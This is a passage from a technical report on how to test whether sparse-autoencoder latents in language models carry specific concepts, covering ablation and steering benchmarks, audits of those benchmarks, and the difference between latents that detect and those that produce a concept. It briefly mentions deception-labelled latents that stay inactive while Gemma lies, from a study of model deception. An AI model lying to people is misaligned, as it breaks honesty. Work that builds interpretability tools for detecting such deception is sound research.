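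General damage is fairly easy to check for. The benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues includes an unlearning test, which tries to remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model by clamping biology latents to negative values wherever they fire. The test runs 16 combinations of settings, discards any that lower accuracy below 99% on questions about history, geography, computer science and human ageing, and reports the lowest accuracy on dangerous biology among the rest. This rules out edits that break the model, but an edit that removed harmless biology along with the dangerous kind could still pass.

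Damage to closely related concepts is harder to rule out, because the experimenter has to think of them first. Suppose an honest witness correctly says that a car was blue. An experimenter clamps three latents and records the probability that the model answers "yes" to each of three questions.

| Question | No edit | Latent for lying | Latent for answering "yes" | Latent for false statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
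| Did the witness lie? | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Was the car red? | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Did the witness make an honest mistake? | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

All three latents have the same effect on the target question. The question about the car identifies the latent for answering "yes", but only the question about an honest mistake distinguishes the latent for lying from the one for falsehood. The strength of a specificity claim therefore depends on which other behaviours were tested.

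### Choosing what to measure

Answer probabilities, like those in the table, are easy to collect and can reveal small changes. Their weakness is that the experimenter chooses both the question and the possible answers. Intervening on a latent might change the model's answer to "Did the witness lie?" without affecting how the model describes the witness in a longer summary of the case.

Free text is closer to what a user sees, but a person or an automated judge has to score it, and the scoring can go wrong. Khan and colleagues' refusal detector, for example, counted repetitive nonsense as compliance. If strong steering makes the model bring up lying in every reply, a judge may also score the replies as deceptive even though none of them contains a lie. The judge needs a definition of the target behaviour that excludes merely mentioning the concept, and a separate score for whether the reply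 still makes sense.

A third option is to train probes on the model's activations and measure how the edit changes their accuracy or scores. Probes are convenient because they give a number for any labelled concept, even one that no short answer expresses. But a probe's score can change without the model's behaviour changing. In the earlier two-coordinate case, the activation was $(3,2)$, the lying probe used only the second coordinate, and the model's answer depended only on the first. Steering latent 3, whose direction is $(0,-1)$, by 2 gives $(3,0)$, which lowers the probe's score from 2 to 0 but leaves the answer unchanged.

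How much a probe can show depends on where it sits. If it uses the same activation that the experimenter edited, none of the model's computation lies between the edit and the measurement. Zero-ablating latent $i$ then changes the score of a linear probe with weights $w$ by exactly

$$-a_i\,w^\top d_i$$

which anyone can calculate without running the model. A probe on a later layer gives better evidence, because the edit has to pass through the layers in between, but the model may still not use what the probe detects.

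### Moving Paris to Japan

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests a model's answers about entities that each have several attributes. Paris, for example, has a country, a continent, a language, a time zone and coordinates. If a latent or group of latents carries only the country, then patching in its value from a prompt about Tokyo should make the model answer that Paris is in Japan but that its people still speak French.

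Karvonen and colleagues adapted the test for sparse dictionaries, using cities and Nobel laureates with three attributes each:

1. Select the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates on which the model's answers are most accurate.
2. Encode the activations at the last token of "Paris" and the last token of "Tokyo".
3. Train a mask with one on/off switch per latent. Half of the training examples reward changing the country, and half reward leaving the other attributes alone.
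4. Copy the values of the switched-on latents from Tokyo to Paris, decode, and let the model finish the sentence.
5. Score the answers on new examples.

For a target attribute $A$, with Paris as the edited city and Tokyo as the source, the scores are

$$\text{Cause} = \Pr(\text{the answer about } A \text{ is now Tokyo's})$$

$$\text{Isolation} = \text{average over other attributes of } \Pr(\text{the answer is still Paris's})$$

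$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac12(\text{Cause} + \text{Isolation})$$

The cause score already gives some protection against mistaking damage for a successful intervention, because a damaged model might stop outputting "France" but would be unlikely to output "Japan" instead. This makes it a stricter measure than a drop in the probability of the original answer.

An edit that does nothing gets about 0 for cause and 1 for isolation, so its combined score is about 0.5. An edit that turned Paris into Tokyo in every respect would also score about 0.5, with 1 for cause and 0 for isolation. Karvonen and colleagues report 0.87 for a supervised method that learns its own directions, which is a more realistic ceiling than 1. A public dictionary that scores about 0.7 is therefore roughly halfway between doing nothing and the supervised method.

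The test also discards the reconstruction error, so its scores include the effect of losing that error. Karvonen and colleagues discarded it because keeping it lowered the scores, often by about 0.02 for the combined score.

Isolation is harder to judge when one attribute follows from another. If an intervention makes a model place a European city in Japan, consistent answers would also place it in Asia, but the isolation score would count the change of continent as a failure. Huang and colleagues note that country entails continent, and that a model may not represent two attributes separately, in which case no method could score perfectly on both. The lying latent raises the same issue, because a model that treats one of a witness's statements as a lie should also treat the rest of the testimony as less reliable. Experimenters need to decide in advance which changes are consequences of the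 concept and which are side effects, or they will penalise a latent for changes that the concept implies.

### Two tests that measure a probe

Targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal are the other two tests in the suite that edit latents to check how well a dictionary separates concepts. Both adapt a method from Marks and colleagues' work on grammar circuits and use zero-ablation. Karvonen and colleagues preferred ablation to steering because steering a few important latents can change behaviour even when a concept is spread over many latents, whereas ablation removes the concept only if the experimenter has found every latent that carries it.

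Targeted probe perturbation starts with texts that each belong to one class, such as biographies of accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers.

1. Train one probe per class on the model's activations, and call the accuracy of the probe for class $j$ $A_j$.
2. For each class $i$, use a probe to find the $N$ latents that contribute most to recognising it.
3. Zero-ablate those latents and measure the accuracy of every probe again. Call the new accuracy of probe $j$ $A_{i,j}$.
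4. Subtract the average drop for the other classes from the average drop for the target class:

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \text{mean}_{i}\,(A_i - A_{i,i}) \;-\; \text{mean}_{i\neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

The formula printed in *SAEBench* has the accuracies in the reverse order, which would give good dictionaries negative scores, so the version here uses drops in accuracy. If ablating the attorney latents lowers the attorney probe's accuracy from 95% to 75% and that of the other probes by 2 points each, the attorney class contributes $0.20-0.02=0.18$.

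Spurious correlation removal asks whether ablation can repair a biased probe. Suppose the only training examples are male professors and female nurses. A probe trained to tell the professions apart can then use gender as well as profession, and will make mistakes on female professors and male nurses. The test finds the $N$ latents that contribute most to a separate probe for gender, ablates them, and measures how well the biased probe now predicts profession on a balanced set:

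$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained to predict profession without the bias. If the biased probe is 65% accurate, ablation raises its accuracy to 75%, and the oracle reaches 95%, the score is $0.10/0.30$, or about a third. Removing information about profession along with gender would lower the score, so both tests also check specificity.

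However, neither test measures the model's behaviour. Both work on stored activations without running the model's later layers, so they are fast but can't show whether the model uses the ablated latents. Descriptions of these tests use "causal" to mean an effect on a probe. Although the tests involve an intervention, passing them doesn't satisfy an interventional criterion as this report defines it.

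### Checking the tests against a known answer

Nobody knows the true list of features that a dictionary should find in a real language model, so it is hard to tell whether a high score is deserved. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026), an audit of the suite, avoided this problem by using synthetic activations, each a sparse sum of directions from a known set of 16,384. Chanin trained 35 dictionaries of 4,096 latents on these activations and added a perfect dictionary, whose latents were the 4,096 most frequent true features and always had the correct values.

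The audit measured true quality by how closely the decoder directions matched the true directions and by how accurately the latents fired when the true features were present. The table shows the rank correlation of each test's score with these two measures across the 35 trained dictionaries. The first two rows are for sparse probing, the correlational test that trains a classifier on a few latents.

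| Test | Latents used or ablated | Correlation with true directions | Correlation with accurate firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 1 | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Sparse probing | 16 | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

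With ten latents, which Chanin treats as the standard setting, targeted probe perturbation scores had almost no correlation with the quality of the directions. Worse, dictionaries whose latents fired more accurately tended to score lower. The test also did better on features that the dictionaries were too small to contain (+0.42), where a good test should find nothing.

In the spurious correlation removal test with ten latents, the perfect dictionary scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones, although the test looks acceptable if we compare only the trained ones. With 500 latents, better dictionaries scored lower. Results on real activations from Gemma-2-2B are consistent with this. As training progressed, the spurious correlation score at ten latents fell for two of four dictionaries, and the probe perturbation score fell for all four when the test ablated 50 or more latents. Chanin recommends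 against using either test.

The figure of −0.03 may not hold in other settings. On three variants of the synthetic data, targeted probe perturbation correlated with the true directions at 0.65 to 0.77. But each comparison involved only nine dictionaries, which should be easier to rank because they included a perfect one and some deliberately broken ones. The audit gives good reason to distrust the score, but not to conclude that it is always uninformative.

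RAVEL needs a real language model to answer questions, so Chanin could not check it against known features. He instead checked whether its results were repeatable by running it five times on the same public dictionary with different random seeds.

| RAVEL score | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | 0.676 | 0.019 |
| Isolation | 0.736 | 0.018 |
| Combined | 0.706 | 0.001 |

The combined score is very stable, but the cause and isolation scores it averages are not. If they varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013. The observed value of 0.001 means that the cause score rose when the isolation score fell, by almost the same amount. This is probably because each run trained a new mask, which struck a different balance between changing the country and preserving everything else. Someone comparing dictionaries can use the average, but measuring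 how much an edit disturbs other attributes requires the isolation score, which is much noisier.

### What the tests catch that observation misses

Another of Chanin's experiments supports editing latents despite these problems. He took a public dictionary for Gemma-2-2B and shuffled its decoder directions, so that every latent fired exactly as before but wrote a different latent's direction. He also made a random-weight dictionary with about as many active latents per token.

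| Test | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing with five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Quality of written descriptions | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| RAVEL, combined | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

The two correlational tests did not detect the shuffling, because they depend only on when the latents fire. All three tests that edit latents lost most of their score. The drop in targeted probe perturbation is less certain than the others, since the original score had a standard deviation of 0.029 across runs. Even so, a latent matched to a concept only by when it fires would still match after its effect on the model had been replaced with an unrelated one.

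The RAVEL scores of 0.29 are well below the 0.5 that doing nothing would score. Because this test discards the reconstruction error, decoding with the wrong directions probably damages the model's answers before any patching.

### Ranking dictionaries and judging one match

The suite was designed to compare dictionaries, but a test that does this badly can still help decide whether a particular latent carries a particular concept. If ablating one latent lowers the attorney probe's accuracy by 20 points and leaves the other four probes' accuracy unchanged, that is a clear result about the latent's direction and those five probes, even if the average over all classes ranks dictionaries incorrectly.

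A good RAVEL score for a dictionary is weak evidence about any one of its latents, because the mask can select any number of them. When *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (July 2026) ran the test for the country a city is in on three dictionaries of about 65,000 latents, the masks selected 12,900, 2,828 and 3,654 latents. Many of these may matter only for particular cities, but a set that size is too large to count as a match for "country". To judge a match, the experimenter should patch only the matched latent and report its cause and isolation scores separately.

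A dictionary can have high true quality in the synthetic audit and still lack a single latent for some concepts on a list. As Chanin points out, people's concepts may correspond to combinations of a model's features. For example, a model could have one feature for the capital letter L and another for the lowercase letter. A perfect dictionary would then have two latents, and neither would match "the letter L" on its own.

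When a mask can choose from thousands of latents, it is also unclear whether the dictionary needs to have learned anything. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov et al., 2026) compared trained dictionaries with ones whose encoders or decoders stayed frozen at their random starting values. Chanin and *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* both report that these random baselines matched or nearly matched trained dictionaries on sparse probing and causal editing, and Chanin reports the same for written descriptions.

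Poor reconstruction may explain the apparent conflict between this result and the random column in the previous table, where editing collapsed. A dictionary with entirely random weights presumably reconstructs activations very badly, and the RAVEL score includes the resulting damage. So Chanin's result does not settle whether random directions can support successful edits when the reconstruction is good. They might, because 65,000 random directions are more than enough to span the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's activations, and a trained mask could combine individually meaningless directions to produce the required change.

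Whatever the explanation for this result, experimenters need a stronger control than steering along one random direction of equal length. They should repeat the whole procedure, including the search for the best latents, on a random dictionary. If the edits found there are equally successful, the original success is evidence about the search and not about the trained latents.

### Latents that look separate but affect several concepts

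Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, found that observing which concepts a latent's activation tracks does not predict which concepts steering it will change. For example, steering a latent whose activation tracks only sentiment, and not tense or topic, can change more than sentiment.

Researchers generated about 383,000 sentences from templates, each with a known voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They trained several kinds of dictionary on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Standard correlational measures suggested that the latents were well separated, with most tracking at most one concept. Each concept was spread over several latents, though, and probes kept improving until they used at least ten latents.

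Mueller and colleagues then chose a latent for each concept value, such as "positive sentiment", by estimating its effect from gradients. They clamped it at five times its maximum, kept the reconstruction error, and used probes on the model's final layer to measure every concept. Let $\Delta_{ij}$ be the change in the log-probability of concept value $j$ when the experimenter steers the latent for value $i$. The selectivity of the latent is

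$$S_i = \frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_{j}|\Delta_{ij}|}$$

where $j$ runs over the values of the other concepts. Changes within the same concept don't count, because making a sentence more positive should make it less negative. A companion measure, independence, puts $|\Delta_{ji}|$ in the sum, so it is high if a concept responds to its own latent and not to the latents for other concepts.

The target concept value usually rose as expected, but so did many unrelated ones. In dictionaries trained on text where the concepts were almost uncorrelated, average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33. These scores are low partly because selectivity divides the target's change by the sum of the changes in unrelated values. The data has 11 concept values, of which seven to nine are unrelated to any given target. If the sum covers them all, a selectivity of 0.3 means that the target changed two to three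 times as much as the average unrelated value. At that level, the intervention clearly favors the target but still changes unrelated values substantially. The best latents were much more selective, with scores up to 1.21.

Selectivity also doesn't measure the strength of an effect. A latent that changes its target by 0.02 and everything else by a total of 0.01 has a selectivity of 2, higher than the average latent of any dictionary in the study, even though it has almost no effect. The difference between target effect and side effects, as used in targeted probe perturbation, can be large even when the side effects are also large. Reporting the two effects separately avoids both problems.

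Steering two latents at once produced almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. The study calls such latents disjoint, but latents can have additive effects without being specific to one concept. Suppose latent 1 changes sentiment by 1 and tense by 0.5, while latent 2 changes sentiment by 0.5 and tense by 1. Steering both changes each concept by 1.5, exactly the sum, even though each latent affects both concepts.

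Additive effects are still useful because they make side effects predictable. Steering latent 1 by $4/3$ and latent 2 by $-2/3$ changes sentiment by 1 and leaves tense unchanged. That may be enough for an experimenter who only wants to control the model. But this edit combines two latents to isolate sentiment, so it does not support matching latent 1 alone to sentiment.

It is unclear how far the interference extends. Mueller and colleagues clamped latents at five times the maximum, well outside the natural range, where probes trained on ordinary activations may give unreliable scores. The latents they steered were not necessarily the ones that best tracked each concept, so part of the disagreement may come from comparing different latents. They also measured the outcome with a probe near the model's output rather than from the output itself. The study covers four concepts in template sentences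 on two small models, which is enough to show that correlational separation doesn't guarantee specific effects, but not to show how often separated latents have nonspecific ones.

### Whether the effect repeats across prompts

Specificity on one prompt could be an accident of that prompt. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* examined how far a latent's effects repeat. It ablated the same latent in Gemma-2-2B on many prompts where it was active, and each time recorded the change in the model's score for every word in its vocabulary. If $v_1,\dots,v_n$ are these changes, each scaled to length 1, then

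$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq k} v_i^\top v_k$$

measures how consistently they point the same way. A latent that always lowers the same words by the same proportions has $C=1$.

Few latents came close to changing one concept and little else. The study compared latents involved in recalling facts, such as a city's country, with latents that were active when the model copied a word or applied a rule from the prompt. The effects of the factual latents more often had a recognisable structure, but describing them usually took several directions. The effects of the copying and rule-following latents were mostly scattered.

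I don't think inconsistent effects on words are enough to reject a match. A latent that helps the model copy a word should raise a different word on every prompt. The lying latent could also look inconsistent even if it has the same function each time. When the question is "Did the witness lie?", ablating it should lower "yes" and raise "no". When the question is "Was the witness honest?", it should do the reverse. The two changes point in opposite directions, so $C=-1$ for this pair, although in both cases the model has stopped treating the statement as a lie. The study has a separate category for latents whose effects lie along one line but differ in sign, so this pattern would not count as scattered.

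A better check is to use the concept to predict how the intervention will change the answer to each prompt, then count how often the prediction is right. For lying, the prompts should include questions whose true answer is "yes", questions whose true answer is "no", and some that ask for a name or a summary. Including both kinds of yes-or-no question helps distinguish a latent for lying from one for answering "yes", which would shift both answers in the same direction.

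The study found that some latents were active across several of its tasks, including copying a word and assigning labels. Ablating a shared latent could lower performance on all of those tasks, which might look like general damage even if the model uses the same operation for each. An experimenter who finds side effects should therefore check whether the affected tasks share something before concluding that the edit caused general damage. If they do, the latent may carry a broader concept than the one listed.

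## Latents that detect a concept and latents that produce it

A latent detects a concept if its activation tracks the concept in the input, and produces it if changing the latent brings the concept into the output or removes it. Some latents fire reliably on a concept but have no effect on output that depends on it, while others can bring a concept into the output but never fire when it is present in the input. A criterion based on activations selects latents that detect the concept, and an interventional criterion selects latents that produce it, so the two disagree about any latent that does only one.

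| | Changing the latent changes concept-dependent output | Changing the latent has no such effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fires when the concept is present | Detects and produces: the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet | Detects only: a latent for adjectives in a small model of English grammar |
| Does not fire when the concept is present | Produces only: a toy-model latent that never fires for a feature but can switch it on | Neither: most latents, for any given concept |

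Almost any latent falls in the last cell for almost any concept, so that cell matters only when someone has matched the latent to the concept. The deception-labelled latents that stayed inactive during most of Gemma's lies in *The Secret Agenda* may belong there, if steering them also would not change the lies.

How a latent is classified also depends on the behaviour being tested. Suppose a latent for lying affects the model's verdict on a witness but not the model's own lies. It would count as both detecting and producing the concept when the test measures the verdict, but only as detecting it when the test measures the model's own lies.

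### Scoring latents for detection and production

To find out how often the two roles coincide, Arad and colleagues scored 100 randomly chosen latents at every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, 6,800 in total. Both of their scores rely on a list of the 20 tokens that the latent's decoder direction promotes most. They obtain the list with a technique called the logit lens, which treats $d_i$ as if it were the model's final activation and converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

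$$\ell_i = W_{\text{unembed}}^\top\,\text{LN}(d_i)$$

LN is the model's last normalisation step, and $W_{\text{unembed}}$ is the matrix that turns activations into token scores. $L_i$ is the set of 20 tokens with the highest scores.

The input score measures whether the latent fires on the tokens it promotes. It uses between 20 and 100 sentences that activate the latent strongly, and takes the token with the highest activation from each. If $T$ is the set of these tokens, then

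$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t\in T : t\in L_i\}|}{|T|}$$

The output score measures whether steering makes any of the promoted tokens likely. The model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," while the experimenter adds to the latent 10 times the activation of whichever latent is strongest on that prompt. Let $p$ be the probability of the listed token that now ranks highest, $r$ its rank, and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. The score compares the steered model with the normal one:

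$$P = \left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{normal}}$$

When a token ranks near the top of a large vocabulary, the factor in brackets is almost 1, so the output score is close to the probability that the model's next token comes from the top of the list. Computing the score takes about six seconds per latent on one GPU.

In the first half of both models, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Latents in between scored low on both. About 60% of all latents had an output score below 0.01. A few scored high on both measures, but most had one score near zero.

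### The "primary", "hair" and "contact" latents

The table shows five of the Gemma-2-2B latents that Arad and colleagues use as examples, named after the word each one promotes most.

| Latent | Layer | Input score | Output score | Text under steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| primary | 8 | 0.82 | 0.000005 | At high strength, "school" over and over |
| hair | 22 | 0 | 0.81 | A girl in a crowd whose hair is "a mess" |
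| crime | 19 | 0 | 0.45 | A man saying that a crime would be on his conscience |
| enter | 13 | 0.78 | 0.39 | "into" several times in one sentence |
| contact | 18 | 0.87 | 0.22 | "lenses" several times in one sentence |

The "primary" latent looks like a pure detector and the "hair" latent like a pure producer. Steering with "primary" had no relevant effect at low or medium strength. Steering with "hair" gave a fluent sentence about hair at a suitable strength and only the word "hair" at a higher strength.

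At high strength, though, the "primary" latent made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". Later layers therefore responded to the latent much as they would to the word itself. The output score does not capture this effect because it counts only the 20 listed tokens, which apparently did not include "school".

The "contact" latent works similarly, since "lenses" often follows "contact". But "lenses" is on that latent's list, so the latent gets a substantial output score. Whether a latent appears only to detect a concept or also to produce it can therefore depend on whether a likely next word is in its top 20.

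This also helps explain why few latents score high on both measures. A high input score requires a latent to fire on a word and promote the same word, and a high output score usually requires the model to write that word next. People rarely write the same word twice in a row, so a latent that fires on "contact" is more useful to the model if it promotes the words that come next. Arad and colleagues checked this by measuring how strongly each generated word is associated with the latent's top listed word in ordinary text. Latents with input scores of at least 0.1 tended to generate words that often appear with the top word, whatever their output score. Latents with high output scores and low input scores tended to generate the top word itself.

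A latent with an input score of zero can still detect something. The "hair" latent fires on some text, but not on the words it promotes. It might fire on "she brushed her", and so detect a context in which "hair" is likely to be the next word.

Both scores use the tokens that the latent itself promotes, rather than concepts from an outside list. A high output score shows that steering with the latent does roughly what its decoder direction suggests, but not that the effect matches the latent's label. For example, a latent labelled "deception" based on the passages it fires on could have a high output score because it makes the model write "hair".

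### How much the output score improves steering

Arad and colleagues first tested the output score by continuing 50 short prompts while steering and counting the listed tokens in each 20-token continuation. The average count was 0.5–0.6 for all latents and 1.1–1.4 for those with output scores of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of latents at random did not raise the average. Filtering by output score also raised it within the later layers alone, where the unfiltered average was about 0.8. The same list defines both the score and the outcome, so this test mainly shows that an effect on one token after one prompt carries over to longer text and other prompts.

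A better test uses AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering methods in which each latent comes with a separate description of its concept. The steered model answers ordinary instructions, and a judge model gives each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so a zero on any one makes the overall score zero. The test used 1,000 concept-latent pairs from two layers of Gemma-2-9B.

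| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, as AxBench published | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Latents, new run without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Latents, new run with output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, a weakly supervised steering method | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting the model to include the concept | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Filtering the latents multiplied Arad and colleagues' score by about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31, compared with their own unfiltered run. The two- to threefold gain they report compares their filtered latents with AxBench's published scores. At layer 31, three-quarters of the improvement over the published score was already present in the unfiltered run. They suggest that the instructions they sampled, or instability in the judge's ratings, may explain why their unfiltered score was higher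 than the published one.

The filter also removes concept-latent pairs that fail, without looking for a better latent for the same concept. The filtered average therefore covers only concepts whose latents passed, while the other methods' averages also include concepts the filter would have dropped. Filtering this way is reasonable for finding latents that steer well, but an evaluator measuring coverage would have to count the dropped concepts as failures.

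### Latents chosen for detection that also steer

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found that latents chosen for how well they detect a topic can also be good at producing it. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post with topics such as "baseball". Their procedure matched latents to tags in four steps:

1. For each post, calculate the share of tokens on which the latent fires.
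2. Predict that the post has the tag if this share is above a threshold.
3. Score the predictions with a version of F1, a measure that is high only if the latent fires on most posts with the tag and few without it.
4. Drop tags that appear on fewer than 50 posts and latents with output scores below 0.001, then keep the 50 best pairs.

They clamped the selected latents in Gemma-2-9B, keeping the reconstruction error, and rated the answers with AxBench's method. On several forums, the average came close to AxBench's published LoRA score but stayed below prompting. When they removed the output-score filter and selected latents only by detection, performance fell only modestly. They call this surprising, because a latent that correlates with a concept does not necessarily affect the output.

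They tested two layers, one of which was layer 17 of 42, in the first half of the model, where Arad and colleagues found output scores near zero. A latent for alcohol at that layer clearly both detects the concept and produces it. When the steered model was asked for the French for "good evening", it answered "Bonsoir" and then warned against drinking too much.

The two studies measure different things, so they disagree less than they seem to. The input score measures whether a latent promotes the single tokens that activate it most. Jørgensen and Hansen measured how well a latent's firing tracks a person's label across whole posts. Their judge also accepts any text on the topic, so a warning about drinking counts even if none of the latent's 20 listed tokens becomes likely after a neutral prompt.

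They also selected the best detectors from dictionaries of about 131,000 latents. This shows that some excellent detectors are also producers, but it is little evidence about detectors in general. The concepts may also have been easier than AxBench's, since prompting scored higher on them too. Easier concepts can't explain the whole improvement, because steering also closed most of its gap with prompting in the ratings for including the concept. But the procedure did not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with a public dictionary, so the result may depend on the model, the dictionary or both.

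### Directions that match although the latent never fires

Researchers also match latents by direction alone, which can credit a latent with a concept it does not detect. Bal (2026), an independent researcher, examined this in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, using a toy model whose true features are known. The model is trained to compress 32 features into eight numbers and then reconstruct them. It learned to represent only 22 of the 32.

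Bal trained dictionaries of 128 latents on the eight numbers and matched each of the 22 features to the latent with the closest decoder direction, ignoring sign. A good dictionary allowed four latents to be active at once, and a deliberately degraded one allowed 13. He then presented each feature on its own, zero-ablated the matched latent, and measured the effect on the model's output for that feature and for the others.

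In the degraded dictionary, 17 of the 22 ablations had no effect. In the good one, two of the 22 had no effect, even though both latents matched their features with a cosine similarity above 0.9999. Bal calls these latents causally inert. In every case, the latent never fired in 500 samples containing its feature, so there was nothing to ablate.

Checking activations would have identified every one of these cases without any intervention. The finding is therefore that two correlational criteria, one based on directions and the other on firing, gave different results. None of the cases is a latent that fires for its feature but has no effect.

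The paper's abstract also overstates the result by saying that up to 77% of the features that passed a cosine threshold of 0.90 were inert. That figure is 17 of 22 matches, but some of the 22 were below the threshold, and the paper identifies only one of the 17 inert matches as above it. When Bal retrained everything with a fully repeatable procedure, 18 matches in the degraded dictionary passed the threshold, and three of those never fired. In the good dictionary, all 22 passed and two never fired. In earlier training runs with the degraded settings, only about 11% of features passed, so these counts vary widely between runs.

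Bal also tested a public dictionary for GPT-2 small with 83 handwritten concepts. The true directions of these concepts are unknown, so he estimated each one by a difference of means and lowered the matching threshold to 0.5. Seven latents passed, and one of them never fired for its concept. With so few cases, the true rate of such failures could be from below 1% to nearly 58%. One latent was the closest match for eight different concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, which is another reason to doubt matches based on direction alone.

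### Steering a latent that never fires

The two inert latents in the good dictionary could still control the features they never fired for, because the toy model stored some features in pairs with opposite directions. Suppose feature 1 has the direction $(1,0)$ and feature 8 has the direction $(-1,0)$. The model's output for each feature is the ReLU of the activation's projection onto that feature's direction. If a latent has $d=(1,0)$ and activation $\text{ReLU}(h_1)$, its direction lies on the line that both features share.

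| Feature present | Latent's activation | Edit, keeping the error | Output for feature 1 | Output for feature 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | None | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | Ablate | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | None | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | Ablate | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | Set to −1 | 0 | 1 |

The encoder can't give the latent a negative value, so the latent is inactive when feature 8 is present, and ablating it changes nothing. But an experimenter can set it to a negative value, which moves the activation along feature 8's direction and switches that feature on. In Bal's good dictionary, steering one such latent changed the intended feature 310 times as much as the average other feature. The degraded dictionary had three more latents like this, for a total of five, and all five had large, specific effects in the negative direction.

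If the criterion allows negative activations, this latent meets the criterion for two opposite features. If it allows only activations that the encoder can produce, the latent meets it only for feature 1, which fits how the dictionary uses the latent. Taking the sign into account when matching would also have avoided the false match, and might have found a different latent that does fire for feature 8.

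A real dictionary might have a latent that activates on honest statements and, when set to a negative value, makes the model treat a statement as a lie. This latent would be useful for controlling lying even though it never activates on a lie.

### Grammar latents with no effect on grammar

The clearest examples of latents that detect a concept without producing it come from an early study of very small models, *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*. Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained two-block transformers on artificial languages, including arithmetic expressions and a simple fragment of English. The models followed the languages' rules more than 99% of the time. Dictionaries trained on the output of the first block contained latents that closely tracked the grammar.

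In the arithmetic model, one latent fired exactly when the sequence needed one more expression to be complete. Menon and colleagues gave the model unfinished sequences and clamped this latent at its maximum, at zero and at minus its maximum. If the model used the latent to determine when to stop, clamping it high should have made the model stop after one more expression. On the four prompts they report, which needed four, one, two and eight more expressions, the model always generated the right number. Clamping the adjective latent in the English model likewise had almost no effect on the mix of parts of speech or on whether sentences were grammatical.

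The arithmetic model must have used a count of the expressions still needed, because it could not have completed the sequences correctly without one. But it apparently did not rely on this latent alone. Other latents may have carried the same count, as in the either-is-enough case. The edits may also have been too weak, because Menon and colleagues stayed within each latent's maximum.

Menon and colleagues then changed the training objective so that it rewarded latents with predictable effects. Let $l_1$ and $l_2$ be the latent activations on two tokens of the same sentence, and let $g$ be the rest of the model, from latents to output. The new term penalises the squared difference between the output of a blend and the blend of the outputs:

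$$\left\| g\big(\lambda l_1+(1-\lambda)l_2\big) - \big[\lambda\, g(l_1)+(1-\lambda)\,g(l_2)\big]\right\|^2$$

with $\lambda$ drawn at random between 0 and 1. In the English model, the new dictionaries had latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, and clamping them had the expected effects. Turning up the adjective latent produced more nouns, because only a noun can follow an adjective in this grammar. Sentences became less grammatical as soon as the mix of words moved far from normal.

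No such latents appeared for nouns, pronouns or conjunctions, or for anything in the other languages. Menon and colleagues suggest that the new term favours concepts with simple effects. An adjective affects what may follow in the same way wherever it appears, but what may follow a noun depends on whether the noun is a subject or an object. A training objective can therefore make latents more causally effective, but it also influences which concepts get a latent.

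The adjective result shows how easily an experimenter can test for the wrong behaviour. Someone who expected an adjective latent to produce more adjectives would have rejected a latent that worked correctly.

### Effects on probes and effects on translation

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, tested whether two larger models, Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, use the same latents for grammatical concepts such as plural or past tense in different languages. For each concept and language, they trained a probe on layer 16 activations and used gradients to find the 32 latents that most influenced the probe. Up to half of these latents were the same across languages.

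Ablating all the latents shared by at least two languages lowered the average accuracy of the Llama probes to 61%, close to chance. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of them lowered it to 64%. But the probes used activations from the same layer as the dictionary, so these results don't show whether the model itself also uses the latents.

To test the model's own behaviour, Brinkmann and colleagues picked one shared latent per concept by inspecting the text it fired on, and clamped it while Llama translated sentences between English, French, German and Turkish. They then gave the finished translation back to the unedited model and used the probes to check whether, for example, a present-tense sentence had become past tense. Clamping one latent often changed the intended concept and rarely changed any of the others, but for some concepts it was often insufficient.

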